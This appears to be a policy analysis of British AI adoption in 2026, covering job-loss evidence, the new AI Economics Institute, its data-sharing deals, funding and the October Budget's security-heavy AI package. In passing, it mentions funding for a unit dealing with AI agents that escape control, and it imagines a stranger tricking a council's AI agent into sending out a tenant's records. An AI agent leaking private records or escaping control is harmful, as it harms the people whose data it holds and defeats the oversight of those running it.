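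Still, in the ONS survey, six times as many of these businesses reported a decrease as an increase. That does not prove a net loss, because AI may also create jobs at the companies that build and install it, and a firm that only uses AI will not know about those.

Job cuts are much more common among firms with AI systems built for their own operations than among those that use only general tools such as ChatGPT. Etheridge and Morais's *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* analysed the answers of nearly 700 firms to the British Chambers of Commerce survey. About one in ten had custom systems, and roughly one in five of those had cut staff because of AI, compared with 3 per cent of firms that used only general tools. The result is uncertain because these proportions imply only about 14 firms with both a custom system and job cuts. Some of these firms may have wanted to reduce their staff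 from the start and bought AI to do it.

It is still a warning for ministers, who want businesses to move from casual use of AI to redesigning how they work. If deeper use reduces staff numbers, reassuring figures from a period of shallow use are a poor guide to what will happen if the government succeeds.

Employers expect larger effects. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5 per cent. If the executives' average applied across Britain's private sector, which has about 28 million workers, about 200,000 jobs would be lost. In October 2026 the accountancy firm Deloitte reported that 52 per cent of finance chiefs, many of them at large British businesses, expected AI to reduce headcount (The Straits Times, *AI to cut headcount at more than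 half of British firms*, 2026).

Such predictions have been too high before. In a worldwide survey in 2025, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce staff numbers at their organisations, but a year later only 14 per cent reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. If the finance chiefs overestimated to the same degree, about 23 per cent of their firms would cut jobs instead of 52 per cent, which is still several times the share in the ONS survey. In McKinsey's later survey, 39 per cent expected reductions over the next year, up from 32 per cent a year earlier.

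### Johnson's and Jones's warnings

In June 2026, Simon Johnson warned that too many companies saw AI as a way to cut staff rather than to create new products and kinds of work. Johnson is a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT and had just agreed to chair the government's new AI Economics Institute. He thought the main danger was another deep shock to people whose skills become obsolete, rather than mass unemployment, according to Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI to replace white-collar*, which summarised a Financial Times report. He expected people on lower-middle incomes and those starting their careers to suffer most, while high earners with AI skills became more productive.

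Johnson and Tomlinson could both be right, because employment might keep rising while a 45-year-old claims handler moves from a £32,000 job to a £25,000 one. Johnson cited the 1990s and 2000s, when automation and foreign competition hurt some workers and places much more than others. He wanted governments to encourage uses of AI that give people new tasks, and to reconsider how heavily they tax work compared with capital.

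Darren Jones, a Labour MP and former Cabinet minister, was more worried about the total number of jobs. In September, he warned that if AI eliminated jobs faster than new ones appeared, tax revenue would fall just as more people needed benefits, according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026). He also feared a "populist backlash".

The public finances are vulnerable if AI replaces workers. The Treasury collects about £10,800 a year from a £35,000 salary: £4,500 in income tax, £1,800 in the worker's National Insurance and £4,500 in the employer's. Suppose the employer replaces the worker with software that costs £10,000 a year. The employer saves £29,500 and, if it keeps all of this as profit, pays about £7,400 more in corporation tax. The Treasury is then about £3,400 a year worse off, before paying the worker any benefits.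 It would lose more if the employer could shift the profit abroad.

If the worker soon finds another job at similar pay, however, the Treasury gains revenue, because it collects the extra corporation tax as well as the usual taxes on wages. Jones's warning therefore depends on new jobs appearing too slowly, and the surveys show no sign of that nationally so far. But the government has to plan for that risk in advance, because taxes take years to redesign.

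By November, the government was describing the risk more cautiously than Tomlinson had in March. Catherine Fookes, a Labour MP, asked how the Department for Work and Pensions was monitoring AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs. The minister Andrew Western replied on 30 November that the government was watching AI's potential "to drive both job creation and displacement" (Fookes and Western, 2026, *Labour Market*). He cited research, free training and help for young people entering work, but did not say whether he expected the new jobs to outnumber the lost ones. He also gave no figures for graduate or entry-level jobs.

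## The AI Economics Institute

Western gave no figures for graduate jobs, but he mentioned the AI Economics Institute, which should eventually be able to produce them. In the Mais lecture, Reeves had promised to create the institute to monitor AI's effects on productivity and jobs, as Learmouth reported in *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* (2026). She launched it at the AI Adoption Summit on 8 June as a joint research body of the Treasury and DSIT, with Simon Johnson as chair.

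According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute took over DSIT's Future of Work Unit, including its research programme, trade union contacts and access to LinkedIn data on skills and jobs. Its remit covers the size of the gains from AI and their distribution across regions, income groups, industries and generations. It provides evidence and leaves policy decisions to departments.

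The government called it the first government-backed institute "of its kind in the world", but whether it is the first depends on how narrowly one defines the category. Germany's labour ministry set up an observatory on AI, work and society in 2020, though the British institute has a wider remit, including trade, competition between firms and the public finances.

### The AI Security Institute as a model

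The government modelled the new body on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests powerful AI systems and develops technical standards to reduce their risks. AISI sits inside government but hires specialists from outside the civil service and has enough autonomy to work quickly. The economics institute is set up the same way, with a team of civil servants and outside economists, researchers and analysts.

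AISI can experiment on a model by giving it the same task a hundred times and changing one instruction. The economics institute cannot rerun the British economy without AI, so it has to compare firms, workers or places that use AI to different degrees and work out whether something else explains the differences. It also has to wait, because a firm that buys AI this year may not change its recruitment until next year or later.

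AI companies also have less reason to help. A developer that lets AISI test a model may learn about a dangerous fault before its customers do, but it has little to gain from giving economists data that might show its product replacing junior staff.

### Evidence, models and scenarios

The AI Economics Institute's prospectus (2026) sets out two functions, one of which is to build evidence about the UK. The prospectus lists eight priority questions, which cover how AI spreads among firms, why some firms gain more than others, and what happens to tasks, wages and jobs for different groups of workers. The questions also cover whether income shifts from workers to owners of capital, whether a few firms capture most of the profits, and how AI affects British trade.

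Some of this requires better statistics. If a solicitor uses AI to draft contracts in half the time and halves the price, clients get as many contracts as before but the firm's takings fall. Statisticians who mistake the price cut for a fall in output will miss the gain in productivity. The institute plans to support the Office for National Statistics (ONS) on problems like this. The ONS is also compiling an AI "thematic account", according to its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. A thematic account gathers figures on one subject that the national accounts spread across many industries.

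The institute's other function is to model what the evidence means for the whole economy. Existing models rely on untested assumptions, for example about how readily firms replace workers with AI and how easily those workers move to other jobs. The institute wants to find out how much the results change with each assumption. It will build scenarios with AISI, the Bank of England and the Government Office for Science, covering output, prices, jobs, the public finances and Britain's dependence on scarce computing power, energy and talent.

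The scenarios will vary both how fast firms adopt AI and how the economy adjusts to it. Even at the same speed of adoption, differences in adjustment could have a large effect on unemployment. If AI displaces 200,000 workers a year and each takes three months to find another job, about 50,000 of them will be out of work at any time. If each takes two years, about 400,000 will be.

### What exposure scores miss

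Most estimates of AI's effect on jobs start from exposure, a measure of how many of a job's tasks AI could do. The institute considers exposure useful for finding where the economy may change most, but wants to know how firms actually use AI. Two accountancy firms with the same mix of staff have the same exposure score, even if one has AI prepare most of its tax returns and the other bans it. Exposure alone is also a poor guide to how many jobs will be lost, as IPPR's scenarios range from none to nearly eight million.

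Several other sources could help:

| Source | What it could add | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' usage data | Which tasks people give to AI, and how this changes | Rivals' customers; effects on pay and jobs |
| Tax records | Who works where, at what pay, and when they start and leave | Occupation; use of AI |
| Employers' own data | How a firm has reorganised its work | Firms that do not volunteer |
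| LinkedIn | Changes in job titles and skills | People without a profile |
| ONS business survey | Whether a firm uses AI, and how extensively | Which of its workers use it |

The institute plans to explore ways of linking public and private data. One source can often fill gaps in another, but only if researchers can match records for the same firm or worker.

### Testing whether AI reduces graduate hiring

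The institute could, for example, study graduate recruitment, because AI's role in its decline is still uncertain after studies of exposure to AI and job advertisements. It could start with firms that have told the ONS whether they use AI. HMRC's payroll records show whom each firm employs, and education records show who has recently graduated. Researchers could link these records, using codes in place of names, to count the new graduates each firm hired each year.

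They could then compare firms that started using AI in 2025 with similar firms that did not. The results might look like this:

| | Graduates hired per 1,000 staff in 2024 | In 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Similar firms without AI | 20 | 17 | −3 |

In this invented example, hiring fell by three graduates per 1,000 staff even at firms that did not adopt AI, perhaps because of higher employment taxes or a weak economy. AI might account for the further fall of three at the firms that adopted it. But those firms may have been planning to hire fewer people anyway, so researchers would check whether hiring in the two groups had followed similar trends in earlier years. The evidence that AI reduced hiring would be stronger if hiring fell most at the firms that used AI most, and in the kinds of work they gave it.

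Tax records would also let researchers follow each year's graduates wherever they went. The harm would be small if as many as before found well-paid work within a year, mostly at firms without AI, but serious if many were still working in bars two years later. Researchers cannot distinguish between these outcomes by studying job advertisements.

The institute may not be able to run such a study yet. In June the UK government promised only to look into which HMRC and ONS records researchers might be allowed to use.

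### What companies agreed to share

Reeves told the summit that leading businesses had "pledged to share critical data and insights". The UK government describes its *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026) as voluntary, and the agreement commits them to much less. Firms will share "aggregated data", which may include examples of how they use AI, support their staff and redesign their work. The agreement does not mention figures for hiring, redundancies or pay. Firms need not share sensitive information and "remain in control of what they choose to provide".

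Aggregating and anonymising the data protects the firms but prevents researchers from matching it to tax records. The graduate study would therefore have to rely on the ONS survey or on firms that agreed to share more.

The signatories are also unlike most employers. On the day of the summit, the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* listed 33 of them, but the agreement lists 37. At least ten sell software or cloud services, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce. None is a supermarket, a hotel chain, a care provider or a builder. Two are business groups, the British Chambers of Commerce and techUK. TechUK presented its signature as support for the institute. Examples from BT or HSBC could still be useful, but the institute cannot use this group to estimate AI's effect on British firms in general.

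The signatories agreed to review progress after six months, in December 2026. They could use the review to agree on a few figures that every firm would report in the same way, starting with how many entry-level staff it hires.

The AI companies' promise is no firmer. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft "commit to close collaboration" in a joint statement with the government. They say they will share insights about AI use in Britain, "including by building on data and analysis already published by labs". The statement names no dataset and sets no penalty for a company that shares nothing new. Its only deadline was for the government to set up a working group with the four companies by the end of June.

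Neither document lets the institute make a company hand over data. Microsoft signed both and owns LinkedIn, so the institute depends on one company for three kinds of information.

### How independent it can be

The institute's parent departments, DSIT and the Treasury, have a stake in what it finds. Both promoted the adoption target, and the government based its £120bn estimate for 2030 on a DSIT method that overstates the gain. A good early test of the institute's independence would be whether it checks the estimate and publishes a lower one if the evidence supports it.

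The institute will publish "selected analysis externally where it supports open debate", but the prospectus does not specify who will select it. If the institute completed ten studies of AI and jobs and withheld the five that found losses, the public would get the wrong impression even if every published study were sound. The prospectus also describes the institute's planned dashboards on AI adoption as "cross-government", so some may stay internal. By contrast, the law sets out the OBR's independence and its duty to publish forecasts.

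Johnson was close to the government before he became chair. Ministers appointed him an AI ambassador in November 2025, to be a "standard bearer" with public services and businesses, according to BusinessCloud. He also leads the prize for firms that use AI to help workers. But he has a secure career at MIT, where he co-directs the MIT Stone Center on inequality and the future of work, and he has not simply repeated ministers' reassurances. In July he said that some early-career office tasks were "definitely in the line of fire", as Wong reported in *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem* (2026).

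Relying on company data creates a different pressure, because a company that dislikes a finding can stop cooperating. Researchers may become cautious even if no one threatens them. The institute would be less vulnerable if it based its main results on tax records and ONS surveys and used company data only to add detail.

There is still a good case for putting the institute inside government. Outside researchers can wait a long time for access to tax records, and a body that belongs partly to the Treasury should find it easier to get HMRC's help. Its findings can reach officials while they are still deciding, instead of a year later in a journal. Companies may also share more with a body that can keep commercial details confidential. The institute also has no policy of its own to defend, because it does not set any.

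The institute could publish its conclusions without losing any of these advantages. It could announce each study at the start and publish the results by a fixed date, leaving out confidential details. It also plans to commission outside research, and academics who are free to publish could challenge its results.

### Staff, publications and funding

In June the government named only the institute's chair and gave no staff numbers. It said that a director and a chief economist would lead the institute's operations and analysis, and that an advisory board would draw on academia, business and labour market institutions.

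The AI Economics Institute called its prospectus an "initial research outlook" that would evolve, but it appears to have published little since then. Nearly six months later, the exchange between Fookes and Western on graduate jobs referred to new money for the institute but not to any findings from it.

Western put that money at "an additional £23 million" from the October Budget. Four days before the Budget, HM Treasury had announced £10m a year to lead the UK's work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry. This is probably the same money. Day-to-day budgets run only until March 2029, so £10m in both 2027–28 and 2028–29, plus £3m for the last months of 2026–27, would come to £23m.

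Western did not say how many years the £23m covers, so it could also be what remains of a £30m budget, at £10m a year for three years, if the institute has already had £7m. Either way, adding the two announcements together would count the same money twice.

If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £5m a year would pay for 50 people and leave another £5m for data and outside studies. That would be a respectable research group, but small compared with AISI. The 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240m, according to Out-Law News, and the Treasury added £120m in October 2026. Some of the difference is reasonable, because testing advanced models takes a lot of computing power and AISI has to compete with AI companies for staff.

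### Cooperation with the G7

Since August 2026 the government has also planned to open the institute to cooperation with other G7 countries. The most obvious joint project would be writing the common survey question needed to rank the seven countries by AI adoption.

Cooperation could also help separate AI's effects from those of British policy. Britain's 2025 rise in employers' National Insurance did not apply in Germany or Canada. If graduate hiring fell just as sharply at firms that use AI in those countries, the tax rise would be a less likely explanation for the fall in Britain. Governments are unlikely to send one another their citizens' tax records, but each could run the same analysis on its own records and share only the results.

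## What the next government kept of the pledge

By August, when ministers planned this cooperation with the G7, the Chancellor who had made the adoption pledge had left the Treasury. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026, and John Healey, a former Defence Secretary, had become Chancellor. Narayan became AI minister with a seat at the cabinet table. The new government also formed an AI Taskforce and moved AI policy from DSIT to the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Labour stayed in power, so the change of ministers was a fairly easy test of whether the pledge would outlast the people who made it.

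### How firmly a promise binds

Some government promises are much easier to drop than others.

| Kind of promise | Example | What a new government must do to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | The fastest AI adoption in the G7 | Stop mentioning it |
| Target with a measure and a date | Training 10 million workers in AI by 2030 | Withdraw it, or miss it in public |
| Funded programme | £100m of Bridge AI grants | Cancel it, and still pay for any contracts already signed |
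| Legal duty | Net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 | Ask Parliament to change the law |

Reeves's pledge of the fastest AI adoption in the G7 was an aspiration rather than a target, because without an agreed statistic or a date, nobody can show that Britain has missed it. The training target and the grants supported the pledge but were separate commitments, and ministers could keep both even if Canada, for example, adopted AI faster.

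Ministers do not control what firms in Britain or Japan buy, so a law requiring Britain to adopt AI faster than Japan would be absurd. A duty to publish comparable figures every year would be more practical, but it would not guarantee success. A 2015 Act commits Britain to spending 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, but it only requires ministers to explain a shortfall to Parliament, so they were able to cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021 without repealing it. The AI pledge does not require even a yearly explanation.

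Healey also kept the fiscal rules he inherited from Reeves. One of them requires tax receipts to cover day-to-day spending, and the OBR, an outside body, checks at each Budget whether the Chancellor's plans comply. In *Budget 2026 speech*, Healey (2026) reported that he met this rule with £15bn to spare in 2029–30. He had a strong reason to keep the rules, because lenders might have charged the government more if he had dropped them. But people would also have noticed if he had let the rules lapse, because they had a measurable target, a date and outside checks.

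### What ministers say now

Reeves had already left the pledge out of a major speech on 14 July, six days before she left office. In *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2026 speech* (Reeves, 2026), she restated the three big choices of the Mais lecture, now describing the second as a drive to build the jobs, industries and innovations of the future in Britain. She mentioned the Sovereign AI Unit, the quantum commitment, the hardware plan and the AI Economics Institute, but not the aim of adopting AI faster than the rest of the G7.

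Healey (2026) did not repeat the pledge in *Chancellor John Healey's Growth Speech 2026*, his first long statement on growth, given on 7 September. He said that every firm, hospital and school could benefit from AI, and that it would change the labour market in ways that not even economists fully understood. He promised not to let the opportunity "pass Britain by", but also not to let the technology "proceed with no oversight".

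He did keep one of the measures behind the pledge. To help businesses adopt new technology, he aimed to have powers ready in 2027 to relax rules for supervised tests. That fits the timetable for legislation that Reeves gave in June.

Narayan (2026) called public safety his "non-negotiable priority" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October. He said the Prime Minister had given him a cabinet seat because the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe. He hoped for several benefits, including higher productivity for British businesses, new medicines and more time for care workers to spend with people.

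Narayan concluded from the industrial revolution that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The lesson also applies to the adoption pledge, which had no law behind it and no body responsible for checking it.

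None of Healey, Narayan or Burnham appears to have used the phrase "fastest AI adoption in the G7", or anything close to it, since July, though a minister could have repeated it in a written answer that attracted no attention. They do not seem to have withdrawn the pledge either.

The new Chancellor, Healey, did not discard all of Reeves's ideas. He firmed up her plan to share national taxes with regional leaders, saying in September that every mayoral authority would receive a share of local income tax from 2028.

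Ministers still cited G7 rankings. In September Healey said that Britain's economy had grown faster than any other in the G7 in the first half of the year. The Treasury's Budget document later called this the "joint-fastest" growth, level with the US. Anyone can check and correct such a claim because all seven countries publish comparable GDP figures, but they do not publish comparable figures for AI adoption.

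Public anxiety about jobs may be another reason for the silence. Days before the Budget, Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts in an efficiency drive involving AI (Koopman, 2026, *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*). Bank workers could easily take a promise of the fastest AI adoption in the G7 to mean rapid redundancies. Healey's new line, that AI must not "leave workers behind", is easier to defend.

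### The Budget of 28 October

Healey's first Budget was mainly about energy bills, the cost of living and the public finances. Its AI package of more than £700m equalled about 5 per cent of the £14bn a year in extra debt interest that the OBR expected the government to pay. HM Treasury had announced most of the package four days earlier, and Koopman reported the additions on Budget day. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) is the source for three of the smaller items.

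| Purpose | Measure | Amount | Share of £700m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | 24% |
| Security | AI Security Institute | £120m | 17% |
| Security | Centre to find weaknesses in critical computer systems | £70m | 10% |
| Security | National Cyber Shield | £60m | 9% |
| Security | National Agentic Security Unit, for AI agents that escape control | £40m | 6% |
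| Security | Cyber security for hospitals, schools and councils | £24m | 3% |
| British suppliers | Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | 9% |
| British suppliers | Sovereign AI's R&D Procurement Scheme | £60m | 9% |
| British suppliers | Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | 3% |
| Adoption | Local AI partnerships | £30m | 4% |
| Research | AI Economics Institute, over three years | £23m | 3% |
| Other | Remainder, perhaps including a new AI centre in Manchester | About £30m | 4% |

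Security gets £479m, or 68 per cent of the package, about 16 times the £30m (4 per cent) for adoption. Leaving out the £24m for public services, which is mostly ordinary cyber security, lowers the security share to 65 per cent. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) found a similar share in the first announcement, £415m of £621m. None of these totals includes the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised the biosecurity laboratory.

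The £30m will fund partnerships with mayoral authorities to support local businesses, including small ones, and teach workers AI skills. This could reach the hotels and shops that much of the June package missed. But if the money were spread across all of Britain's businesses, each would get less than £6.

A broader definition of adoption changes the result considerably, because several of the security measures involve public bodies using AI. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend computer networks, the new centre will use AI to find weaknesses in them, and the biosecurity laboratory will use it to detect biological threats. Adding these to the procurement scheme and the local partnerships gives £320m, or 46 per cent of the package. But most adoption statistics count the share of firms or workers using AI, and use by a few specialist teams would hardly change that share in Britain.

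The small figure for adoption also does not mean ministers cut spending on it, because a Budget mostly announces changes and the June package of over £200m was separate. Together, the June and October announcements come to at least £230m for adoption, but ministers promised about twice as much for security in the October Budget alone.

### Security as a condition of adoption

The Treasury argued that Britain will gain from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand attacks, and that greater security would give investors confidence and "help drive adoption". It did not present the package as a change of priority.

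This is clearly right for some organisations. Suppose a council wants an AI agent to answer tenants' emails, and the agent needs access to housing records. If a stranger could trick the agent into sending them someone else's file, the council would be sensible to wait. Better ways to detect and stop misbehaving agents would make it easier for the council to go ahead.

The council would also need to know who pays if something goes wrong. Ministers plan to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of Valliance, welcomed the Budget's focus on safety but told Koopman that businesses needed clearer guidance. A cautious council might refuse to use the agent until the government decides who is liable, however good the country's cyber defences are.

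The Treasury's argument fits some of the security spending much better than the rest. The four cyber measures, which deal with threats that could make an organisation avoid AI, cost £194m, or 28 per cent of the package. The AI Security Institute may also help, if buyers trust models more because it has tested them. But the argument doesn't fit the largest item, biosecurity, because firms are not delaying AI purchases over fear of engineered viruses.

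Security spending also does not give firms a business case for AI, which most firms without it say they lack. A roofer still has no reason to buy a safer product if it doesn't save money. Many small firms do worry about privacy, but national cyber defences do little to resolve a manager's doubts about putting customer records into a chatbot.

The Budget is therefore better seen as a change of priority, with some benefits for adoption. The change may have been sensible, because the state can achieve more by paying for things the market would neglect, even if AI adoption matters more for growth. A business that gains from AI already has a reason to pay for it, and British adoption was rising quickly before Reeves made her pledge. But no single business has much reason to pay for detecting a new disease, because almost all the benefit would go to other people.

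New rules on AI could affect adoption more than any Budget measure. Five days before the Budget, Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister hints at Budget measures as UK weighs tougher tech rules* that the government was considering tougher regulation. Narayan had promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but by December ministers wanted to seek international agreement first, through the G20 presidency that Burnham has decided to use largely for AI. Strict rules could slow firms down, but many firms do not know what the law allows, and clear rules could help them.

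### Adoption without the slogan

Work on adoption continued under the new government. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), published the day after the Budget, found that business use of AI had doubled. If the Chancellor had still been campaigning on the fastest adoption in the G7, he would have had good reason to want that figure in his Budget speech. The business department now publishes the survey and the Cabinet Office publishes the AI Champions' plans, so it is less clear which minister would be accountable for the pledge.

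Business groups have taken up the idea of a race. The British Chambers of Commerce called its November collection *How the UK can become an AI Adoption Superpower*, and its introduction suggests that becoming one of the world's most successful adopters may matter more for Britain than building the most powerful models. Being one of the most successful is a looser goal than being first in the G7. In the opening essay, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the company Evident, argues that Britain can win this race by applying AI throughout its economy. Narayan wrote one of the forewords, so he has not turned against adoption.

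Opposition politicians have given ministers little reason to return to the pledge. The Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer challenged the £400bn growth figure, but his challenge did not concern how fast Britain adopts AI. Ed Vaizey, a peer and former Conservative digital minister, wrote in the Chambers' collection about turning the strengths of Britain's technology industry into wider adoption. His essay suggests some cross-party support for the aim, though it is not party policy.

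Burnham's ministers will next set out their long-term priorities in a 10-Year Plan and the 2027 Spending Review. In either, they could give the pledge a measure, a date and a budget, or replace it with a target that does not depend on the other six G7 countries' progress.
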